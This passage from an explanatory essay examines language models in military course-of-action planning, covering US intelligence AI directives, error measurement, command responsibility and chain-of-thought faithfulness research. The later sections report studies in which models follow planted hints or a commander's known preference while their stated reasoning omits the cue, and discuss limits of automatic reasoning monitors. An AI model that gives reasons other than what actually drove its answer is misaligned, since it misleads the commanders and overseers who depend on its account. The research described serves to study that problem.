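US intelligence agencies have gone further than the planning manuals in writing rules for AI. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also called ICD 505, keeps people accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's recommendations. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that their staff can still follow ICD 203 and ICD 206, and must keep data traceable from the AI's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable.

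ICD 505 also entitles people who receive intelligence data to know when AI produced or substantially influenced it, for example through a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent this. ODNI issued the directive in the last days of the Biden administration and amended it under the next one. The directive is now on an archive site, so a staff should confirm its status before relying on it.

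ICD 505 may not apply to a planner using a chatbot. It exempts AI that a larger department supplies to an intelligence organisation within it, if nobody uses the AI for intelligence purposes and it does not run on intelligence networks. Drafting a march table on GenAI.mil would seem to qualify for the exemption, but asking the same chatbot what the enemy intends might not.

ODNI has also issued citation rules for AI. ICS 206-01, signed in December 2024, covers AI-generated reporting and services in work that uses public or commercial information, according to Federal News Network. The analyst must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it, according to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*. A note that says only "source: chatbot" would not be enough, because a different model version, prompt or set of background instructions can produce a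 different answer.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, so these rules already have AI-generated work to govern. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as having no human author. Ellis is more reserved about the agency's plans in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), where he expects AI to draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but not to "do the thinking for our analysts". Such software could catch a missing endnote or an unapproved likelihood term, but checking whether "likely" was the right word requires evidence about the enemy.

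### Testing a model against the standards

An intelligence office in the US Air Force's 55th Wing has asked how anyone could verify that a language model meets ICD 203. Its note, Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, warns that a model may state falsehoods or invent sources, that it is hard to understand how a model reaches its results, and that the same input can produce different outputs. Such variation conflicts with the duty to explain changes in judgment. If a model forecasts an attack when asked on Monday and a withdrawal when asked on Tuesday, and nothing has happened in between, the analyst has no new evidence to explain the change. The note is undated and models improve quickly, so a staff needs compliance figures for the version it uses.

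*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in intelligence work that uses public sources, found that demonstrations had substantially outpaced evaluation. Standard benchmarks, checks for invented content and assessments by human analysts were largely absent. A staff that wants to apply ICD 203 to a model therefore has no established error rate to use and would have to measure the model's errors itself.

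The simplest measure is the rate of factual error, but the result depends on whether one counts claims or documents. Suppose a model writes ten answers, each with 40 factual claims, two of them wrong. Five per cent of the claims are wrong, but every answer contains an error. The difference matters for a COA because a commander receives a whole document. If each of 40 claims had a 97 per cent chance of being right and the errors were independent, only about 30 per cent of such documents would be free of error. Factual errors also appeared in a brigade exercise with AI-generated COAs, which a later section covers.

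To measure the accuracy of a draft's citations, a tester has to open each one, because it can lead to a document that does not exist or to a real one that does not support the claim. An endnote on the northern bridge's load limit, for example, might lead to a real engineering survey that gives only the bridge's width. The tester should also count the claims that lack a citation. If a draft makes 12 claims and gives citations for ten, and eight of those citations support their claims, then 80 per cent of the citations are sound but only 67 per cent of the claims have support.

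The remaining measurement is calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the claims it rates at 80 per cent turn out to be true. Calibration is not enough by itself. If half of all nights bring shelling, a model that gives every night a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help the commander judge whether shelling is more likely tonight than on any other night.

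Calibration also takes many cases to establish. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 20 independent claims a 95 per cent chance each, two or more would still prove false about a quarter of the time. A staff can check hundreds of claims about bridges and roads, but it will see few enemy decisions in one campaign, and a model that is well calibrated on bridges and roads may still be poorly calibrated on those decisions.

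*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which tests whether language models can draft reports on cyber threats, separates tasks in a way that planners could copy. Part of the drafting stage requires a model to extract technical signs of an attack from an article and match the attacker's behaviour to a standard catalogue, which testers can mark against known answers. Another part assesses whether the report adds useful context, using criteria from human experts. A single score for both parts could hide poor judgement behind accurate extraction.

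### Twelve claims

Small error rates add up when a plan depends on many claims. Suppose the recommended crossing needs 12 things to be true, including the depth of the ford, the number of working bridging vehicles and the position of the enemy's guns. Each claim is 97 per cent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 12 are right is

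0.97¹² ≈ 0.69, or about 69 per cent.

A plan that rests on 12 "almost certain" claims can have only a roughly even chance that all 12 are true. ICD 203 applies that term to probabilities from 95 to 99 per cent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 12 are true is 54 per cent when each is 95 per cent likely, 69 per cent when each is 97 per cent likely, and 89 per cent when each is 99 per cent likely.

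Overconfidence makes this much worse. If a model gives each claim a 95 per cent chance of being true but is right only 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all 12 hold is about 7 per cent rather than 54 per cent.

Errors in a real plan are seldom independent. Suppose all 12 claims come from one survey and are either all right or all wrong. There is then a 97 per cent chance that all 12 are right and a 3 per cent chance that all 12 are wrong. At the other extreme, if no two errors ever occurred together, the chance that all 12 are right would be 64 per cent. Dependence changes how often errors occur together, but the average number of wrong claims is 0.36 per plan in every case.

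Most plans will fall between these extremes. If one survey determines whether eight claims are right, and the other four claims are independent, the plan in effect depends on five things, and the chance that all are right is about 86 per cent. The staff should therefore check the survey first.

Checking is also less effective when the checker is likely to make the same mistakes as the model. If an officer catches and corrects nine out of ten errors, the chance that all 12 claims are right rises from 69 to about 96 per cent. But an officer who checks the claims against the same outdated map that the model used will miss the map's errors. A second language model may also repeat the first one's mistakes, especially if it reads the same documents.

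A plan can survive some false claims. The brigade can still cross with five bridging vehicles if it needs only four, and a branch plan lets it use another site. If the ford and the bridge each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being usable, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is. That figure is too high if a single flood could close both. The staff should therefore identify which claims the COA cannot succeed without, and which of those share a source, before it checks the rest.

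### Approved documents and enemy intent

A common solution to these problems is to give the model better sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. The model can then use the latest engineering survey instead of relying on its training data, and include a citation that an officer can open.

Retrieval from approved documents is an improvement for facts. If the collection contains the bridge's load limit, the model can use that figure instead of a guess. But approved documents can be out of date, and the model can misread them, as it did when it mistook kilograms for pounds. The 55th Wing's note raises its concern about invented sources in a discussion of systems that use retrieval, so an officer still has to open the cited sources.

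Judging enemy intent requires interpretation, and retrieval helps less with that than with gathering facts. *AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, divides intelligence work into collecting information about the world and making sense of it. Retrieval mostly helps with the first task. The brigade's documents may report that enemy fuel trucks moved west on Tuesday, which would fit either a withdrawal or preparations for a counterattack from the west. The answer may not be in any approved document, and the enemy commander may not have decided yet.

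Sometimes a captured order states the enemy's intention. This is strong evidence, although the enemy may have changed the plan or planted the order. The model may also retrieve an earlier assessment in which analysts judged a counterattack likely, meaning a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. That assessment is evidence of what the analysts thought. If the model cites it to support the sentence "the enemy will counterattack", it presents their estimate as a fact.

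Retrieval can also bring in material that should not affect the estimate. ICD 203 forbids analysts from letting a policy preference influence their judgements. If a planner asks one model for both an enemy estimate and a COA, and the prompt includes an email from the commander favouring the southern route, the model may underestimate the enemy in the south. The email might not appear in the model's stated reasons. The intelligence section can reduce the risk by preparing the enemy estimate first, without the email.

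A model may still help staff judge intent by proposing explanations that a tired analyst has overlooked, and ICD 203 requires analysts to assess alternatives. For the fuel trucks, it might suggest a withdrawal, a counterattack or a routine resupply, and list what the staff would expect to see in each case. Bridging equipment moving east would count against a withdrawal. The intelligence officer can send a drone to look for it, and estimate the likelihood of each explanation after seeing the pictures.

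## Does it matter how a recommendation was reached, and who must defend it?

Planning doctrine mostly requires a staff to give reasons that other people can check. It does not require a true account of how anyone thought of the plan. If the brigade's operations officer first thought of using the southern ford while off duty, she may still brief it if it passes the viability tests and compares well with the alternatives. A language model may be able to give checkable reasons without a true account of what led to its answer, so a staff needs to know how much the lack of a true account matters.

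### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), separated the context of discovery, in which somebody thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show others that it is sound. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a doze, when he saw a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaved in the laboratory, regardless of how he had thought of it.

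Military planners also get ideas in ways they cannot fully describe. Søren Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers for a 2022 study and concluded that commanders make key planning decisions through professional judgement, discretion and intuition. The formal planning steps let everyone else test what intuition has produced.

The same reasoning applies to the model that cited the upstream dam when the commander's email had determined its answer. If the staff calls the dam and confirms that the river will drop on Wednesday night, the ford will be passable whatever the model based its answer on. Rejecting a sound crossing because of where the idea came from would be a mistake, and possibly a serious one.

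This view treats officers and machines alike, and it directs effort to things the staff can inspect, such as the river. It is right about every claim the staff has checked. But no staff checks everything, and a commander also needs to know some things that the staff cannot inspect.

### What the commander takes on trust

A recommendation contains arguments, which the commander can examine, and a verdict, which is evidence in its own right if the adviser has good judgement. A hidden influence on the adviser can make the verdict much weaker evidence even if the arguments are still true.

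Suppose the northern and southern routes are equally likely to be the better one, and an adviser picks the better route 80 per cent of the time. A recommendation for the south then raises the chance that the south is better from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose that a model repeats the commander's known preference half the time, and uses that same 80 per cent judgement the other half. The commander prefers the south, for reasons that have nothing to do with which route is better. The model will recommend the south in 90 per cent of the cases where it is better and in 60 per cent of the cases where it is worse. The chance that the south is better, given that the model recommends it, is

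0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, or 60 per cent.

A commander who did not know about the email's effect would put it at 80. Confirming the dam's schedule adds evidence about the ford but does not show that the verdict is weaker than it looks.

The loss is worst where the commander has little to go on except the verdict, most clearly in forecasts of enemy intent. The intelligence officer may judge that the enemy will keep his reserve in the south because he has twice held it back to save fuel. The commander cannot confirm the forecast before the crossing, but can judge whether that is a good reason for it. If the officer actually based the forecast on what happened in last year's exercise, the commander has assessed the wrong reason.

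How a recommendation was reached also matters for judging whether a risk is acceptable, though less, because doctrine leaves that decision to the commander. When an experienced officer calls a risk tolerable, the commander learns how someone with relevant experience weighs it. If a model's answer would have changed had the prompt said "deaths" instead of "losses", the commander learns mainly about the effect of the prompt's wording.

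A hidden influence can also affect every option a model writes. A model that favors the south because of the email may propose a night crossing at the ford, a dawn crossing there under smoke, and a ferry just downstream. These might differ enough to pass the test of exclusivity. The staff could then compare them fairly and never notice that the best option, the northern bridge, was missing. Human advisers have blind spots too, but a staff has several people with different blind spots. If many headquarters use one model, the same bias could appear in the plans of brigades that have had no contact with each other, and an enemy might learn to expect it.

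The model's real reasons for a recommendation also matter when circumstances change. If the dam's operator cancels Wednesday's release, a planner who believed the model's explanation would expect it to stop recommending the ford. But the model may keep recommending the ford and give a different reason, because the email is still in the prompt.

How a recommendation was reached matters to the extent that the commander relies on the recommendation itself instead of on reasons that someone has checked. A staff with two days to plan can keep that reliance small, but if it has only twenty minutes, the commander may have little else to rely on.

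### People misreport their reasons too

Human advisers are also poor at identifying what shaped their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left, while 40 per cent chose the one on the far right. Asked why, they cited qualities of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and almost all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

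Another of their experiments is more like the email example. Students memorised pairs of words, some of which the experimenters had chosen to prompt a particular answer later. "Ocean" and "moon", for example, were meant to make students think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. On average the cues doubled the share of target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this position often infer a likely cause from common beliefs about why anyone would make such a choice, much as an onlooker would.

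People will even explain choices they did not make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they swapped it for the rejected one by sleight of hand. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, and some justified the "choice" with a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

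Introspection may still be informative despite these experiments. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people are much more accurate when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they are asked for causes afterwards. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, participants detected about 80 per cent of the swaps for choices where an interviewer had first led them back through how they had chosen. This small study suggests that patient questioning recovers information that simply asking "why?" does not, though a hurried commander is likely to ask only that.

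Officers choosing a river crossing, unlike shoppers choosing stockings, work for hours on a high-stakes decision, and colleagues follow much of their reasoning as it develops. A commander can also question an officer repeatedly and may have known her for years. If she once lost a vehicle in a river, the commander can allow for her caution near water. A model will also answer follow-up questions, but the commander doesn't know its habits as well. However, the staff can delete the email and run the model again, which they can't do with an operations officer.

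Shared training lets a commander follow an officer's reasoning quickly and notice a missing step, but it is less helpful for detecting a false account of how the officer reached a recommendation. If people build explanations from common beliefs about what makes a good choice, officers from the same staff college will build similar explanations, and a false one will seem consistent with doctrine. A language model that has learned from the same manuals can also produce such an explanation.

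Responsibility probably matters more, though its effect depends on timing. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability found that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend the commitment. An officer who has read the commander's email is therefore open to the same influence as the model, although she, unlike the model, has a reputation to lose if the crossing fails.

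No staff officer can give a perfect record of what caused a recommendation, so that standard should not be demanded of a machine. This comparison does not establish that models' explanations are as reliable as officers'. Testing that requires experiments with models, which the next two sections cover.

### What AI policy adds

Military AI policy addresses process, but the main US, NATO and British documents use different terms for it, and not all of them cover planning tools.

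| Policy | Relevant requirement | Does it reach planning tools? |
|---|---|---|
| US defence AI ethical principles (2020) | "Traceable": relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit | Yes. They cover combat and non-combat uses |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, updated 2023) | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | No. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
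| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | "Explainability and traceability": AI applications are appropriately understandable and transparent | Yes. They cover AI applications generally |
| UK JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) | Relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs | Yes. It covers AI across defence |

None of these requires each explanation to be faithful. The American principle mostly concerns how people build, document and run a system. A contractor could meet it with good records of the training data and test results and still not know why the model recommended the ford. NATO's and Britain's wording comes closer because it covers whether people understand the application or its output, but "appropriately" leaves whoever applies it to decide how much understanding is enough. The intelligence directive ICD 505 is more specific,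 but it may not apply to a brigade's planners.

All four appear to remain in force in late 2026. NATO kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put much more weight on rapid adoption but does not seem to have cancelled the 2020 principles. Enforcement looks weak. Congress's audit agency found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The rules could also change quickly. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or revise the department's directives without congressional approval.

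The House Armed Services Committee wants to close the gap in the weapons directive. Its version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including planning systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported this in June 2026, while the bill was still a proposal. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check one another as they work. An AI system may consider the same factors, he said, but an outsider can hardly see how it weighed them.

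### Who answers for the plan

Command responsibility has a military and a legal meaning. In the military sense, commanders answer for everything their units do or fail to do. They can delegate authority, but they keep the responsibility. In the law of armed conflict, commanders can be criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. A language model cannot bear either kind of responsibility. No one can court-martial it, and if a staff could pass blame to the software, nobody would answer for a crossing that went wrong.

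Three planners from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI during a large training exercise. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, they wrote that their brigade did not use it to set the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. They attributed this limit to the nature of command rather than to any regulation, writing, "It is the function for which an officer is commissioned."

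They also kept AI from generating the COAs. The plans officer built the concept at the map with the commander and the operations officer, then talked it through for about twenty minutes. Software transcribed him, and an AI tool turned the transcript into a draft order. Someone in the room could therefore always explain the reasons for the plan. This mostly solves the problem of knowing how a recommendation was reached, but the staff gives up any ideas the model might have had.

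If a model does propose the COA, an officer still has to brief it and take questions. A commander might reasonably ask:

- Which facts does this depend on, and who confirmed them?
- Which assumption would sink it if it were false, and how soon would we know?
- Why this over the bridge, on the criteria I set?
- Which options did you drop before I saw them?
- What did the model contribute, and what had it read about my preferences?
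- What news would make you change the recommendation?

Replying that "the model preferred it" answers none of these questions. An officer who has done the staff work can answer most of them without mentioning the model. If an officer has to put each question back to the chatbot, she cannot defend the recommendation, and the commander should probably treat it as an idea for the staff to develop.

AI can help an officer prepare to defend a recommendation. The brigade's executive officer had a tool write hard questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main force broke through thirty minutes early. The officers still had to find the answers. The three planners recommend that before a headquarters adopts AI tools, it name the person who validates each type of product. They also recommend that it use version control and keep one authoritative copy.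 Their section chiefs needed these controls because the tools produced polished text with errors.

### What a later inquiry would need

An inquiry into a failed or unlawful operation has to establish what the commander knew at the time. The best-known precedent concerns General Lothar Rendulic, who ordered the devastation of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge, because he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to him. Lawyers still cite the case for the rule that a court should judge a commander on the information available at the time.

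With an AI-generated COA, some of that information is in the software. A record would need to include the prompt, every document the model received (including the email), the model's version and standing instructions, its original output, and the options the staff discarded. It should also show what people changed, what they checked and when. The model's visible reasoning belongs in the record too, but an investigator should treat it as further output rather than a reliable account of how the model reached its recommendation.

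When the US government faced questions about reported AI-enabled strikes that led to civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without that basic fact, an inquiry cannot establish which version of a system ran or what it recommended.

A signature alone does not show that an officer exercised judgement. Witnesses at a September 2026 hearing in Washington on AI targeting warned that human approval may not ensure human control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a second-hand Russian summary of the coverage, adds that it becomes hard to tell whether the operator made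 any meaningful judgement about the target before a strike. Planners usually have more time than targeteers, but their approvals can raise the same doubt. If the log shows that an officer approved a COA with 40 factual claims eleven seconds after it appeared, an investigator can conclude that the officer did not check them all first.

Planners who receive an intelligence claim also need to be able to trace it to its original evidence. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces began planning a response, but the report was false, and AI had helped to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

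US record-keeping rules could leave gaps in the record of how a staff used AI. The National Archives advises agencies to keep AI use and results as a record if they rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business. But Wilkinson (2026) explains in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that agencies decide for themselves when a personal convenience becomes a federal record. A planner who asks a chatbot for three crossings and then writes a fourth by hand might in good faith consider the chat a convenience, even if the fourth borrows its timetable from the second. The commander could prevent this gap by telling the staff in the planning guidance to keep every exchange related to a COA.

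### When full explanation may be impossible

Some officers think that demands for explanation will soon be unworkable. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) argues that advanced AI will devise strategies beyond human ability, and that commanders will find more creative strategies harder to understand. It cites Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake, but it proved pivotal. The paper concludes that such systems will be inherently unexplainable in real time. A system might give a reassuring explanation that has little connection to its computation, and a commander under pressure could not tell it from a true one.

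One proposal would replace explanation with cross-checking. Several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem. If their answers agreed, the recommendation would go to the commander; otherwise, people would investigate. This follows the practice in artillery, where crews fire only when independent calculations of the firing data match within a tolerance.

Hill and Blair are right that we shouldn't ask for a full account of the AI's computation, since nobody asks for one of an officer's brain. But the selection rationale that doctrine requires is about the operation, and their historical example suggests that a startling plan can have a good one. In 1863 General Grant cut loose from his supply lines to attack Vicksburg from the rear, and General Sherman expected disaster. Sherman understood the plan and could name its weak point, which was supply. Grant was betting that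 his army could manage without a secure supply line. A staff could state that assumption, test it and prepare a branch plan.

Others dispute that a model must be hard to understand to perform well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for many high-stakes decisions, designers can build understandable models that are about as accurate as opaque ones. Her examples, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, are much better defined problems than planning a campaign. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and used example positions to teach them to four grandmasters, who then solved similar positions better. People can evidently learn some of the concepts a machine has developed, but this took study that no commander would have time for during a battle.

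Cross-checking has its own weaknesses. Unlike a firing calculation, which ballistics can settle, a campaign plan has no right answer to check against. It is also hard to make the checks independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

The scheme also works against creativity, which is the reason for adopting it. A brilliant plan that only one system found would fail the test of consensus, as Grant's plan would have if Sherman had given the second opinion. Human reviewers would then have to decide whether the plan was brilliant or faulty, and they would need reasons they could check.

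## Does a model's visible reasoning show what produced its answer?

A model's visible reasoning only partly shows what produced its answer. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found language models whose answers follow something in the prompt that the chain of thought leaves out. The chain of thought seems to be more informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning. Staffs will meet both situations, because working out a crossing timetable is hard but echoing a commander's preference is easy.

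Nobody can compare a chain of thought directly with the computation behind an answer, because there is no agreed way to turn that computation's huge number of arithmetic operations into sentences. One substitute is to judge the chain by how it reads. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful, using signs such as skipped steps or an argument that seemed to work backwards from its conclusion. They labelled 185 of the 790 chains that led to a correct answer as unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 that led to a wrong answer as faithful. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the chain is faithful. The labels can also be wrong, since a smooth but false account can pass as faithful. Most researchers instead change the prompt or the chain and see what happens to the answer.

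### How a hint test works

A hint test plants a cue in the prompt and checks whether a model that follows the cue acknowledges it. The usual version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to C.
4. Read the chain of thought in those cases and count how many acknowledge the hint.

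Suppose the hint changes the model's answer on 30 of 100 questions, and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint on 21 of those 30. The faithfulness rate is then 70 per cent. This rate excludes the 70 questions on which the answer did not change.

The test gives good evidence about one influence, because the tester planted the cue and saw the answer change. It gives little evidence about other influences. A chain can pass by mentioning the professor's influence and still omit the effect of the order of the options. The answer can also change by chance, because a few extra words in the prompt may be enough to change it if the model is almost evenly split between two options. Careful testers estimate how often that happens.

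*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful. Treating the omission as proof assumes that a model's internal computation could be written out completely as a step-by-step story. A chain might omit the hint and still report other steps that mattered. This is a fair point about the chain as a whole, but it does little to help a commander who wants to know whether one particular email influenced the answer.

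Cases in which the answer does not change are also hard to interpret. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, found that models kept their correct answer in 67 to 76 per cent of instances, and that many of the chains of thought in those instances did not mention the misleading cue. Omitting a cue that did not affect the answer may be harmless, but it means that a reader cannot rely on the chain to list the information the model was given.

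Newer models may also give testers fewer cases to study. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less often than earlier models, which made its existing tests less informative. The post's position, according to its title, is that such tests still mostly work.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this test in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, they suggested an answer in the prompt. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy the most, by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 sets of reasoning questions, and the models gave other reasons for the wrong answers in their chains of thought. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness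 is overstated* explains, the design compares similar cases that differ in one biasing feature. If that feature changes the answers and no chain of thought mentions it, something other than the written reasoning must be affecting the answers.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, and used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. A forum summary with the same title adds that training models to use their chains more effectively made the chains somewhat more faithful, but the gains soon levelled off.

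### Twelve models and 498 questions

Two models are a small sample for a general claim. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are published for others to run. They came from nine model families and had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Young used 300 questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with one, for a total of 41,832 runs.

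The five text hints moved an answer to the hinted option 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs that contained them. The sixth hint only rearranged the options and seldom worked. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint. It found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. Two models, each with 32 billion parameters, scored 56 and 81 per cent.

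The kind of hint made a large difference, and so did the method of marking.

| What the hint claimed | Cases | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
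| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The last column comes from a second method, which searched each chain for telltale phrases, then sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. Its overall rate was 82.6 per cent. The two methods' results differ most in cases involving the professor. A chain that mentions the professor but supports the answer only with chemistry passes a search for "professor", but a judge assessing whether the argument depended on the professor may fail it. Anyone who quotes a faithfulness rate should therefore say what counted as an acknowledgement.

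The wording of the hint also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the gap is due to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Because scores vary this much with the method, the ranking of hints is more useful to a planner than any single percentage.

The two hints with the lowest rates in the judge's ranking, deference to an expert and consistency with an earlier answer, are also the two that most resemble life in a headquarters. Young guesses that training encourages models to flag rule-breaking but discourages them from presenting themselves as deferential, though the experiment did not test this.

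A model with a high average score can also do badly on one type of hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9 per cent overall, the second-best result, but only 16.7 per cent when the hint was an answer it had supposedly given earlier. A staff that gave it last month's plan and asked for a new assessment would be relying on it in the kind of case where it scored lowest.

### What reaches the final answer

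Many officers will read only the recommendation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses the same runs to compare the chain of thought with the final answer. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where the model chose the hinted option over the correct one.

Hint-related words appeared in the chain but not in the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases. They appeared in both in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B was again the extreme case, with hint-related words in 93 per cent of its chains and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest mismatch rate, at 19.6 per cent.

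These figures probably make the omission look more deliberate than it is. The prompt asked the model to select exactly one option and did not ask it to disclose its sources, so a short answer had little room to mention the professor. Keyword matching is also crude, because it can count unrelated uses of "source" or "evaluation" and miss paraphrases. Even so, a planner who copies the answer into a slide and discards the reasoning may lose the only visible trace of what influenced it.

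### Cutting the chain short and planting errors

Other tests keep the question the same but change the reasoning. In an early-answer test, the researcher cuts the reasoning off partway and makes the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two lines as after forty, the last 38 lines probably did not change it. In an inserted-error test, the researcher puts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue from there.

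Suppose a chain of reasoning states that the ford takes ten tanks an hour, so 90 tanks need nine hours. A tester changes ten to twenty. If the model then concludes that the crossing takes four and a half hours, it used the written figure. If it still concludes nine, it got that number some other way.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues used both methods on a Claude model in 2023, and the results varied widely between tasks. A chain of thought changed fewer than 10 per cent of the answers on three of eight question sets, but more than 60 per cent on a set of algebra word problems.

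Jia and Mu (2026) looked for a pattern in that variation in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Their main results cover 21,238 such continuations by Google's Gemma-2-9B.

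The harder the questions were for the model, the more often it followed the error. On school mathematics, where it normally got 86.5 per cent of questions right, it followed the error in 3.9 per cent of cases. On MMLU, where it normally got 74.8 per cent right, it did so in 22.3 per cent of cases. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks where it normally got 57.9 per cent right, it did so in 40.9 per cent of cases.

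That comparison is flawed because the school problems received altered numbers while the harder arithmetic problems received misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the two types of error. Misleading statements in school problems led to wrong answers 6.5 per cent of the time, while altered numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the effect they could explain came from the difficulty of the problems rather than the type of error.

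They are pessimistic about automatic monitoring because the visible reasoning carries little signal on easy tasks, and on hard ones an error spreads before a monitor can intervene. A planning staff is better placed because it usually has time to read the reasoning. If the model assumes that a ford can take ten tanks an hour and an officer sees that the figure should be six, the officer can correct that line and ask the model to redo the rest. On a hard problem, the correction is likely to change the answer.

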